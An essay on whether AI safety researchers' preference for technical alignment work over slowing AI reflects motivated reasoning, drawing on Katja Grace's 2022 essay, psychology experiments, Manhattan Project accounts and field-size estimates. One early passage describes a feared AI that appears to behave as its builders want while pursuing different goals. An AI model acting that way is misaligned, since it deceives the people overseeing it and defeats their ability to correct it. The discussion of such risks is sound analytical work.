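# Motivated reasoning among AI safety researchers: the pull of technical work and the reluctance to oppose other projects

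## What is the charge, and who made it?

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a certain conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or remember evidence. AI safety researchers work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. They have been accused of motivated reasoning because many of them believed that AI could cause human extinction, yet few tried to slow its development or gave much thought to whether anyone should.

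The main source of the charge is Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, and for more than ten years had known people who worried about extinction. She argued that they had dismissed slowing down too quickly, and she spent most of the essay answering the reasons they gave her. But she also suspected that they had other motives they would be less willing to defend, including fascination with building minds, hope of living to see what AI could bring, and discomfort with conflict.

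### Why some researchers fear catastrophe

The fear rests on a short argument, which Grace gave in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She argued that very smart AI systems will probably have goals, meaning they will try to achieve particular things in the world, and that those goals will probably be bad. If very smart agents work toward bad outcomes, the result is likely to be very bad for everyone.

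People commonly give two accounts of how an AI system's goals could turn out bad. Its builders might try to give it human values but get them slightly wrong, and that small error might mean losing almost everything of value. Or training might produce a system that understands its own situation and behaves as its builders want, while its actual goals are quite different.

Grace doubts several of these steps. She told her interviewers that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that a system that copies how people make appointments need not be maximising anything. Systems that learn from many examples also tend to get subtle things right. Image generators produce convincing faces although nobody wrote down what a face looks like, and she thinks human values might be learnable in a similar way. So the charge did not come from one of the field's pessimists. In the essay she remarked that about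 half the AI researchers in surveys were more pessimistic than she was.

AI Impacts runs one such survey, of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues. The latest round took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. For the 2023 round, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Only about a tenth of the people invited to the latest round replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The answers are also guesses about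 an unprecedented event.

Some people inside the companies give similar numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

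### Safety research, capabilities research and slowing down

A person who holds such views can respond in several ways, one of which is to do safety research. Much of this research is technical work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals are acceptable to people, and some is on policy. Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems more powerful. The two overlap in practice, since the same experiment can advance both, and some people take capabilities jobs because they expect to learn skills they will need for safety work.

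Slowing down AI acts on the pace or the order of capabilities research. Grace used the phrase for any of the following:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as a fall in funding would do;
- shifting effort from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes to other work;
- halting categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, which for some systems might mean for ever.

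The measures she had in mind were mostly undramatic and included persuading researchers and funders to stop advancing AI, regulating the production and trade of computing hardware, and publishing less of the research that helps other laboratories. She also suggested that researchers write down precautions for specific future situations, as biologists did for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s.

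Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the essay used "slowing down AI" too broadly. In a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post that linked to the essay, he wrote that restricting access to computing power, persuading people to switch from capabilities to safety work, and agreeing on best practices were quite different things, and that many of them were already happening. He suggested reserving the term for a reduction in how fast the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He agreed with Grace that there was relatively little work on slowing down AI in this narrower sense.

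His objection matters for the charge because the more broadly "slowing down AI" is defined, the less true it is that safety researchers ignored the idea. Grace's definition would count someone who talked a friend out of a capabilities job in 2021, and it is broader than what she found missing.

### What was missing in 2022

Grace granted that her colleagues thought a good deal about restraint. Many wanted to avoid actively speeding up AI. People also discussed "differential progress", which means moving effort from riskier to safer work, and made plans for coordinating a slowdown later, for example when a dangerous system was ready for deployment. But she said people did not consider actively working to slow AI now, and that they approached the idea of slowing it only under other names, not as a direct aim.

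Posts on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, allow a rough check of Grace's impression and Brundage's. The forum's topic page *Slowing Down AI* lists more than fifty posts, and only three are older than Grace's essay. All three date from 2022, including an April post by the pseudonymous author lc, whom Grace credits with noticing a near-taboo on the subject. The count fits both impressions, but it is weak evidence because readers chose which posts to label, and older ones may lack the label.

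The description fits 2022 much better than the present. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, openly proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Anyone who repeats the charge today has to say whether it applies only to the period before 2023 or still holds.

Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research. She thought the natural first guess was "probably", and that people should think a decent amount before dismissing such a large set of measures. Instead, she found that people quickly said "of course not" and then tended to drop the subject.

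### Different standards of ambition

Grace complained about how people judged difficulty, and called this perhaps her strongest view. She illustrated it with a mock conversation in which some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness. Others say that this sounds extremely ambitious, and the proposers answer that it is important and that they are very smart. They work on it for a decade and a half and find it very hard. When somebody then asks whether they should try to stop the dangerous AI from being built, they reply that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they are not delusional.

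She wrote that people met enormous obstacles in technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treated an obstacle to coordination as a reason to stop. She compared this to asking a friend to the beach. A friend who wants to go will find a towel and a car, while one who doesn't will mention the wind, a parcel due later and the time of dinner, and will raise a new difficulty whenever someone removes an old one. She added that if people had treated technical safety this way, there would be no AI safety community, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

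Perhaps coordination really is harder than alignment, and people were applying the same standard to both. Grace thought it far from clear that coordination was harder. Her colleagues understood alignment to mean designing safe versions of machines capable of taking over the world, and doing so before anyone else built dangerous ones. It is hard to name a regulation that is plainly less achievable than that. A difference in risk could also justify treating the two differently. A failed campaign may make enemies, whereas a failed proof usually does no harm, so a careful person might hold the campaign to a higher standard before starting it. The complaint therefore shows that the difference in treatment needs a reason, but not that the reason was a bad one.

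Grace's colleagues did offer reasons. The best known was the race argument, that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will build the dangerous system first. Others held that worldwide coordination was hopeless, or that agitating for a slowdown would betray friends at the AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had set out these three reasons in a post that Grace was partly answering. She disputed them and several more on their merits, using simple models of races. Her rebuttals matter to how one reads the rest of the essay, because the race argument could be correct even if some people believe it only because they enjoy mathematics.

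### The motives on Grace's list

Alongside the stated reasons Grace put what she called "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly motives". There are eight:

- People hope that strong and safe AI will arrive in time to save their own generation from death.
- People who value what technology has done for human life find it painful to seem to side with the Luddites.
- Working out how minds work, well enough to create new ones from mathematics, is so deep a project that it feels right to take part.
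- It is uncomfortable to impede someone else's project, and doing so seems to need more justification than working on one's own.
- The words "slow down" call up sabotage or terrorism, so people drop the thought.
- People treat any force that is not zero as unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last for ever counts as no delay at all.
- People assume that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of.
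- There is something close to a taboo on the subject.

Only some of these are motives in the usual sense. Longing to live, love of a beautiful problem, loyalty to technology and dread of a quarrel are wishes and feelings, and each could bias a person's judgement in the way "motivated reasoning" describes. The assumption that restraint is unheard of, if it is wrong, is an ordinary factual mistake, and a list of technologies that people have held back might be enough to correct it. Treating finite forces as infinite is, as Grace says, a bad mental habit. A taboo belongs to a group and can silence members who have no wish either way.

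She based the list on conversations, including items that had come up at least once or that merely seemed to her to be going on. She did not count how many people had each motive or measure how strongly it moved them. This evidence is enough to suggest hypotheses, and she claimed little more for it. She warned that the AI safety community was large, that she had only ever had a "one-person window" into it, and that things might be different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. When she wrote that people winced at the plain idea of slowing down, she added that this diagnosis was perhaps unfair. She gave the same caveat, more strongly, when she wrote that people treated finite forces as infinite. She was also unsure that the whole list explained the neglect.

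### Bias, neglect and preference

The essay's wording suggests three different claims, which readers easily confuse. Grace calls many opinions on the subject "poorly thought through" and in error, which is a claim about beliefs. She also writes that people "dismissed and ignored" the option, and to the extent that they ignored it, they may have had no real belief about it. When she calls it "tempting" to aim for safe AI within one's own lifetime, she is describing a desire, which people might still have even if they knew all the facts.

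A mistaken belief is motivated reasoning only if a wish helped produce it, since haste and bad information also cause mistakes. Neglect of a topic may or may not be motivated. A researcher may avoid the topic because thinking about it is unpleasant, in which case her wishes affect what evidence she seeks, or nobody she knows may ever have raised it. A preference she admits to herself involves no error of reasoning. Others may object to her values, and may object strongly if she is risking their lives, but it would be inaccurate to call her biased.

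Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning believes AI might cause extinction. She has two job offers. One is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, and the other is to draft rules that would let governments halt dangerous projects. She takes the interpretability job.

Perhaps she compared the two offers and decided that no government would ever adopt such rules. She had read about treaties that failed and had not looked for any that worked, yet she excused the slow progress of interpretability because she hoped to work in it. In that case her belief is biased. But perhaps she hardly read the second offer. Everyone she admired did technical work, and it did not occur to her that someone like her might draft rules. Or she may think the rules would do more to prevent a catastrophe, but have chosen interpretability because she would enjoy it more.

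Her friends see her make the same choice each time, but they would also see that if she were a gifted experimenter and a poor drafter who had correctly judged where she would be most useful.

Grace reported that over several months of arguing about slowing down AI with people she knew, she had the impression that they were moving toward her view. This would make sense if most of them had never examined the option before, since people who strongly wanted to reject it would probably hold out longer. But they may have agreed out of politeness, or changed their minds because of news about AI in the same months.

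## How can a wish shape what a careful person concludes?

A student who has read only about treaties that failed may believe nothing false about any of them, but a wish may still have misled her by affecting what she looked for. The standard account of how this happens is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the social psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of experiments. She argued that people can believe what they want only when they can find reasons that seem good, and that their wishes affect which reasons they find.

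### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Someone thinking about a serious matter often has both.

People usually reason better when they want to be accurate. In several experiments, psychologists told some participants that they would have to justify their judgements to others. These participants relied less on first impressions than the others did. The instruction worked only if it came before they saw the information, which suggests that it changed how they took in the information, not just how cautiously they answered. But a person who wants to be right may still lack a good method. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did, apparently because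 they thought harder about those details.

A directional goal works through a search for reasons, which Kunda described roughly as follows:

1. The person wants a certain conclusion, and tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer.
2. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it too.
3. If the case seems good enough she accepts the conclusion, and if she cannot build one she gives it up.

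The bias enters at the second step. The person doesn't notice that she has recalled only part of what she knows, or that a different wish would have brought other parts to mind. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from earlier psychologists.

Some evidence for this step comes from experiments on how people see themselves. Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more episodes of introverted behaviour, and recalled them first. In a related experiment, both introverts and extraverts shifted their view of themselves toward the trait that seemed useful, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

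Kunda found limits of this kind throughout the literature. In a 1959 experiment, participants who had told somebody that a boring task was very enjoyable later rated it at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, compared with around −0.45 for participants who had not. Those who had praised the task rated it higher, but still far below "very enjoyable".

If Kunda is right, bias has more room when the evidence is less conclusive. A researcher cannot convince herself that a failed experiment worked when she can see the results. The evidence on whether governments could agree to restrain AI is much less conclusive. There is no settled method for answering the question and the only precedents are distant, so a clever person could build a respectable case either way.

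### Harsher tests for unwelcome evidence

People also seem to set a higher standard for conclusions they dislike. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it forces them to believe one they dislike.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested the idea in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. Ditto and Lopez told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and watched for it to turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who hoped for green waited much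 longer before they accepted the result.

In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information about him, one at a time. They could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Participants who liked the student turned over more cards before stopping than those who disliked him.

People can apply a double standard to scientific methods as well. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Participants criticised the study that contradicted their view more severely, citing valid grounds for criticism such as small samples or missing controls. By the end, the two groups' views were further apart than at the start.

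In that experiment, people on both sides moved toward the conclusion of the first study they read, before they saw the list of criticisms the experimenters supplied. Kunda took this to mean that people accept unwelcome evidence when they can't refute it. It also suggests that having objections ready matters a good deal. Anyone who proposed slowing down AI in 2022 faced ready objections, since the race argument and the claim that global coordination was hopeless were already familiar.

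### When to stop looking

Researchers usually give participants the evidence in laboratory studies, but elsewhere people have to find it themselves and decide when they have enough. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies Gilovich's distinction to that decision. In motivated stopping, a person likes the best answer so far and stops looking for alternatives, while in motivated continuation she dislikes it and postpones judgement until she has more evidence or options.

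Yudkowsky's example of motivated continuation was R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. He was also a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suspected that this gave him a hidden motive to call for more evidence. One reader replied under the post that there was no direct evidence of causation at the time, only an enormous correlation. This makes the example less clear, because a statistician with no stake in tobacco could have made the same argument, though perhaps not for as long.

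Another commenter gave a neater example of choosing when to stop. If someone repeatedly drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines, the share of drops that cross a line can be used to estimate pi. An experimenter named Lazzarini reported a value correct to six decimal places, far more accurate than chance should allow. The commenter's explanation was that he dropped needles in batches of a convenient size and stopped after the batch that brought him to 355/113, a fraction very close to pi, so he could have recorded every throw honestly.

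Yudkowsky offered rough signs for each bias. Stopping is suspicious when someone has reached a comfortable conclusion but hasn't gathered a lot of evidence that would be quick and easy to get. Continuation is suspicious when the evidence is going the wrong way and she asks for more of a kind she knows will take a lot of time and resources to gather. He returned to the subject three days later in *A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*. MinibearRex's repost summarizes that post as saying that choosing is difficult when every visible option is uncomfortable, but one should choose anyway.

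Both signs could apply to the researchers Grace described. Their quick dismissal of slowing down AI fits motivated stopping, since it would not have taken them long to list technologies that societies had restrained. A researcher who found the case for restraint persuasive, but wanted several more years of work on AI governance before saying so publicly, might be showing motivated continuation. But people only have time for a brief look at most ideas, so stopping early is evidence of a wish only if the person would have searched longer had the answer been less agreeable.

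### Two plans with five objections each

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher is comparing two equally good plans that each face five objections. Each objection has a 1/2 chance of looking fatal at first. Of those that do, four in five no longer seem fatal on a second look. She drops a plan if any objection still seems fatal when she has finished.

If an objection gets a second look when it needs one, it defeats the plan with probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1, so the plan survives it with probability 0.9. Without second looks, the plan survives each objection with probability 0.5. The plan therefore survives all five objections with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 with second looks and 0.5⁵ = 0.03 without them.

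| Which objections get a second look | Liked plan survives | Other plan survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Those to the liked plan only | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Those to the liked plan, and half of those to the other | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Those to both plans | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If a researcher takes a second look only at the plan she likes, that plan is about nineteen times as likely to survive as an equally good alternative. She has said nothing false, because each objection to the rejected plan did look fatal, and she could show her notes to a colleague.

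If her second looks are reliable, her view of the plan she likes is correct, and her only error is about the plan she neglected. When she rejects that plan, there is a 58% chance that it would have passed a proper examination. A reviewer who checked only the work she went on to do would find nothing wrong.

The size of the gap depends on the number of objections. With one objection, the chances would be 0.9 and 0.5, a modest difference. With ten, they would be 0.35 and 0.001. Large political proposals and technical alignment both tend to attract many objections, so a slight difference in patience could have a large effect on either.

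The numbers are invented, and the model lets a single unanswered objection rule out a plan. People usually weigh objections against benefits, which would narrow the gap. The model also leaves out why the researcher gave second looks where she did. Perhaps she enjoyed one plan more, or perhaps she had good evidence that second looks at the other would be a waste of time. In that second case, the plans would not have been equally good given what she knew.

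### Judgements of fairness

Wishes can also affect what people think they owe one another. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments in which people negotiated over a legal dispute. Participants read about the same case and were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Each side tended to interpret the facts in its own favour. Babcock and Loewenstein traced this bias to selective evaluation of the facts and concluded that the bias caused negotiations to fail.

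Two sides cannot strike a bargain if their ideas of a fair deal do not overlap. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, one player will hand over at most eight poker chips and another will accept no fewer than twelve, so they reach no agreement and may both lose money. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the negotiators' views of a fair outcome were more biased.

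These experiments bear on one item in Grace's list, the feeling that impeding someone else's project needs more justification than pursuing one's own. That feeling is partly a judgement about who has the burden of proof. People who build AI systems may sincerely think it fair and neutral to ask critics to prove the danger first, while critics may think the same of asking builders to prove safety first.

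### Do different starting beliefs explain the results?

Kunda took seriously an objection from the 1970s. Critics had argued that every experiment on motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. Perhaps people drew self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible.

The modern version of the objection uses Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that she does not have a certain deficiency. She takes a test that gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the result is clear, the probability that she is healthy rises to 99.4%, and she can stop. If the result is bad, the probability that she has the deficiency is

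0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

A patient who is probably healthy despite a bad test result should ask for a second test. She would ask for one only after bad news, even if she had no feelings about the result.

In Ditto and Lopez's paper-strip experiment, people may have waited because they expected the strip to turn green rather than because they hoped for it. Most people presumably think they are healthy. If green means healthy, they expect green, and when nothing happens they may reasonably suppose that the strip needs more time. Edwards and Smith (1996) likewise set out to explain the harsher scrutiny of unwelcome arguments as an effect of prior belief.

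A safety researcher who has watched many political campaigns fail is entitled to be more sceptical of a proposed campaign than of a proposed experiment, though this may look just like a double standard. But if she formed her low starting estimate of a campaign's chances by remembering failed treaties and not successful ones, updating by Bayes' rule will carry that bias into each new judgement.

Experimenters have tried several ways to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs. In one, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. If heavy consumers doubted the article only because they already thought well of caffeine, the men among them should have doubted it too.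 This argument assumes that men and women started with the same beliefs about caffeine, which is plausible but not certain.

The legal negotiations offer a better comparison because the roles were assigned at random, so the two sides should not have differed beforehand. Even there, wanting to win may not be the whole explanation. A person playing a defendant may focus on the defendant's arguments because she thinks that is her task.

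When people freely argue for a position they reject, their attitudes often shift toward it. Kunda reports that this shift disappeared when experimenters gave them a tranquilliser. A tranquilliser doesn't change the evidence or people's prior beliefs, so the result is hard to explain unless feeling plays some role. However, these experiments concern attitudes after an uncomfortable act, and the finding may not apply to how scientists read papers.

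The capital punishment experiment falls somewhere in between. Someone who gives odds of four to one that executions deter crime might reasonably suspect the study that found otherwise. But if the two studies are equally informative, and one triples her odds to twelve to one, the other brings them back to four to one. Her opponents also end where they began, so nobody should become more extreme. People could still move apart without any wish influencing them if they disagreed beforehand about which research methods to trust, and Kunda herself allowed that prior beliefs might account for the result.

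Across many experiments the average effect is moderate. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined studies of partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's politics. The mean correlation was 0.245, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's judgements, and it was nearly equal for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) defended these studies partly by pointing out that scientists and laypeople consider them demonstrations of bias. This is a weak answer to the Bayesian objection that judging information this way can look biased and still be reasonable.

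Motivated reasoning probably does occur, since the caffeine, negotiation and tranquilliser experiments would be hard to explain otherwise. But scrutinising one conclusion more harshly than another does not by itself show that a person is biased. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that "motivated cognition" only describes a process, and that an explanation has to name the need or goal that directed it and say how. Grace lists only candidates for that goal.

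### Does intelligence or expertise protect anyone?

Careful thought does not reliably remove the bias. In an experiment by Kunda and a colleague, participants read a detailed account of a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Those with reason to dislike the finding read closely enough to tell the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones, but they still rated the method as less sound than other participants did. In a study of arguments about raising the drinking age, people who cared more about the issue had more relevant thoughts about it, and a larger share of their thoughts were hostile to the opposing side. They also held more extreme views to begin with, which might explain some of this.

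Professional experience did not remove the bias in bargaining either. Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving views of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

None of these experiments compared more intelligent people with less intelligent ones. Intelligence could plausibly either increase or reduce motivated reasoning, because a person who is good at finding flaws in arguments she dislikes is also good at finding them in her own, if she looks.

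In the example of the two plans, greater skill at second looks doesn't help a plan that never gets one. Knowing the neglected subject better would help, because fewer objections would look fatal at first. If only one in five did, that plan would survive with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, about ten times its former chance. A machine-learning researcher is likely to know interpretability this well, and much less likely to know treaties this well.

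## Does the appeal of building minds draw people to technical work?

Machine-learning researchers know more about interpretability than about treaties partly because they chose to study machine learning, and they may have chosen it because it fascinated them. Grace included this fascination in her list of motives. Researchers who feel it strongly could come to believe that technical research is the best answer to the dangers of AI, or could become so absorbed in the research that they never ask whether it is.

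Several scientists have described feeling this kind of pull, most famously physicists who built the atomic bomb.

### The physicists at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. In 1954 he had to defend his security clearance at a government hearing, where one allegation was that he had kept people from working on the hydrogen bomb. His testimony appears in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript of the hearing.

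In October 1949 Oppenheimer had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer told the hearing that the members had objected because they disliked the weapon, and that they had never said it could not be made.

By 1951 physicists had new ideas, many of them Edward Teller's, that made the hydrogen bomb look workable. Oppenheimer said he found it hard to imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known of them in 1949. In his judgement, people who come across something "technically sweet" build it and argue about its use only after they have succeeded. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb. He also believed that the committee never again raised the moral and political issues in its later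 reports on the hydrogen bomb.

This sounds like a confession that a beautiful problem overcame a moral objection, but Oppenheimer gave another reason later in the same testimony. He said that if the committee had had the technical insight he had by 1954, it would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead at full steam. This is a version of the race argument: a design that is easy for American physicists is probably easy for Soviet ones too, so the new ideas made the weapon more attractive and restraint look less useful. Nobody can tell from the testimony which mattered more. Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge of obstruction, so he had a reason to play down how firm his moral objections had been.

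The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944. He had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and he asked to leave when it became clear that the Germans had given up. He described his decision in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has reprinted as *Rotblat Account*. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and he wanted to know why they stayed.

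Scientists who stayed on the atomic bomb project most often told Rotblat that they did so out of scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others told him that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat added that these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

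The curious physicists put off deciding whether building the bomb was right. The first test took place on 16 July 1945 and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, so anyone who had planned to speak up after the test had very little time.

Rotblat wrote forty years later about why others had not left the Manhattan Project as he had, and he gave no numbers. His colleagues may also have cited curiosity because it sounded more respectable than fear for their careers. Still, his account agrees with Oppenheimer's that the technical success came first and the argument afterwards.

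The two accounts differ on whether anyone dissented. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. But when Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Colleagues who heard only this could not have known that he had left because he thought the project no longer had a purpose.

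### Two people who wanted to build AI

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports a similar admission he made to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

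Hinton could have offered respectable arguments but admitted to a preference instead, so this is hardly motivated reasoning. He also said he did not expect AI before 2070, which would have made the harm seem distant compared with the immediate pleasure of discovery.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of his youth is closer to what Grace had in mind, since he went on to help found the AI safety community. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that in 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in machine intelligence as smart machines design smarter ones, and knew at once that he would spend his life trying to create it.

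His admiration for intelligence led him to beliefs he later gave up. He was sure, for example, that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. When someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to belittle intelligence. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, so he concluded that a far greater intelligence would be far more ethical.

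Yudkowsky learned early to distrust people who wanted to restrain technology. His *Raised in Technophilia* describes a childhood in which scientists and engineers were the heroes, and their opponents were the successors of those who had fought smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. When someone said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either to win easy applause or to regulate the technology out of existence.

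In 1997 or 1998 he was arguing with other enthusiasts about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, when he realised that it could cause human extinction. He suspected that he had missed this because he was too attached to the benefits he expected, but he did not re-examine his other conclusions. He decided that people must develop AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to do this for a different reason.

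Of these four accounts, this one looks most like motivated reasoning, because he kept the plan when his case for it changed. How suspicious that is depends on what else he might have concluded. Suppose the danger from nanotechnology was equally likely to lead an unbiased person to any of four plans: rushing AI, slowing nanotechnology, building defences or warning the public. That person would arrive at his old plan one time in four. If a biased person would nearly always do so, then his keeping the plan roughly quadruples the odds that he was biased, which would take an observer who started at 50% to about 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, and if a superintelligence really was the best protection against nanotechnology, an unbiased person would have reached the same plan much more often.

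Yudkowsky's distrust of regulators also had some basis. He cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines, and causes at least 20,000 by delaying useful ones. He still thinks he was largely right about where opponents of technology went wrong. He describes his mistake as treating the future as something that could not be lost. Excessive caution about medicines is little guide to how cautious to be with a technology that could kill everyone the first time it goes wrong.

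### How much an admission proves

These accounts are good evidence that some scientists feel this pull, because none of the four speakers looked better for admitting it, and Hinton did so in front of colleagues.

These anecdotes are much weaker evidence of how common the pull is. People repeat Oppenheimer's remark because it is memorable, and they would probably have forgotten a physicist who said he stayed at Los Alamos for the pay. Both of Yudkowsky's essays belong to *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series that uses his own history to illustrate irrational belief, so he chose episodes that fit that purpose. We also can't conclude much from people who report no such pull, because in the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people did not notice that their wishes had affected what they remembered.

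It is also hard to know what these men would have done if they had enjoyed the work less. Oppenheimer might have built the bomb out of fear of Germany alone. A person who does something enjoyable for a good reason will truthfully report both the enjoyment and the reason, and may not know whether either alone would have been enough.

The accounts are mostly about building something dangerous, whereas Grace's colleagues were trying to make AI safe. Rotblat's later career suggests how the same attraction might work on them. After leaving Los Alamos, he spent the rest of his academic life on medical applications of nuclear physics, so he could reject the bomb without giving up his subject. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher who has become worried about AI can move into technical safety research and keep working on neural networks, with many of the same tools and colleagues, changing only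 the purpose. She would have to give up most of that to campaign for slowing AI.

That makes technical safety research an easy choice for her, but it may still be the right one. Rotblat's choice was also convenient for him, and it is hard to see anything wrong with it.

### Where AI safety workers are

If many people in AI safety prefer technical work for its own sake, the field should have more technical workers than the problem requires. No one knows how many it requires, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many there are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

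| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 55% |

In 2022, when Grace's essay appeared, technical workers outnumbered non-technical workers by three to one, which fits her complaint. But over the next three years the number of technical workers doubled while the number of non-technical workers grew fivefold, so about 400 of the 700 workers the field gained were non-technical.

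People's tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so something else must have affected where they worked, probably demand. Governments took much more interest in AI after 2022, and some set up institutes that hired policy researchers. In 2020, someone who wanted to work on AI regulation would have found few employers. If opportunities can change the balance so quickly, a shortage of them may explain a good part of the earlier imbalance.

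The figures are rough. They cover only people at organisations the author knew of, which leaves out many academics, and the later count may include groups that the earlier one missed. A researcher at one university centre replied that it had about 18 technical workers, not the 10 given in the analysis.

The "non-technical" category also covers much more than work on slowing down AI. It includes forecasters, lawyers and officials who write standards for products they expect companies to sell. The organisations that the analysis labels as advocacy groups have about 80 workers in total, roughly one for every eight technical workers, and not all of these groups want AI development to slow. Someone could therefore accept that the field has become much more balanced and still think it neglects the option Grace wrote about.

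The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, appears on both lists, as a technical group until 2024 and as an advocacy group since then. Its early members were as fascinated by minds as anyone in the field, but the institute still moved from technical work to advocacy.

Applications may also show a taste for technical work. Fellowships for new technical researchers turn away nearly everyone who applies, while AI safety organisations struggle to hire experienced people to run their operations. Most students who organise university AI safety groups hope to become researchers. But these students usually study computer science or a related subject, and research posts tend to pay better, so they have ordinary reasons to prefer research.

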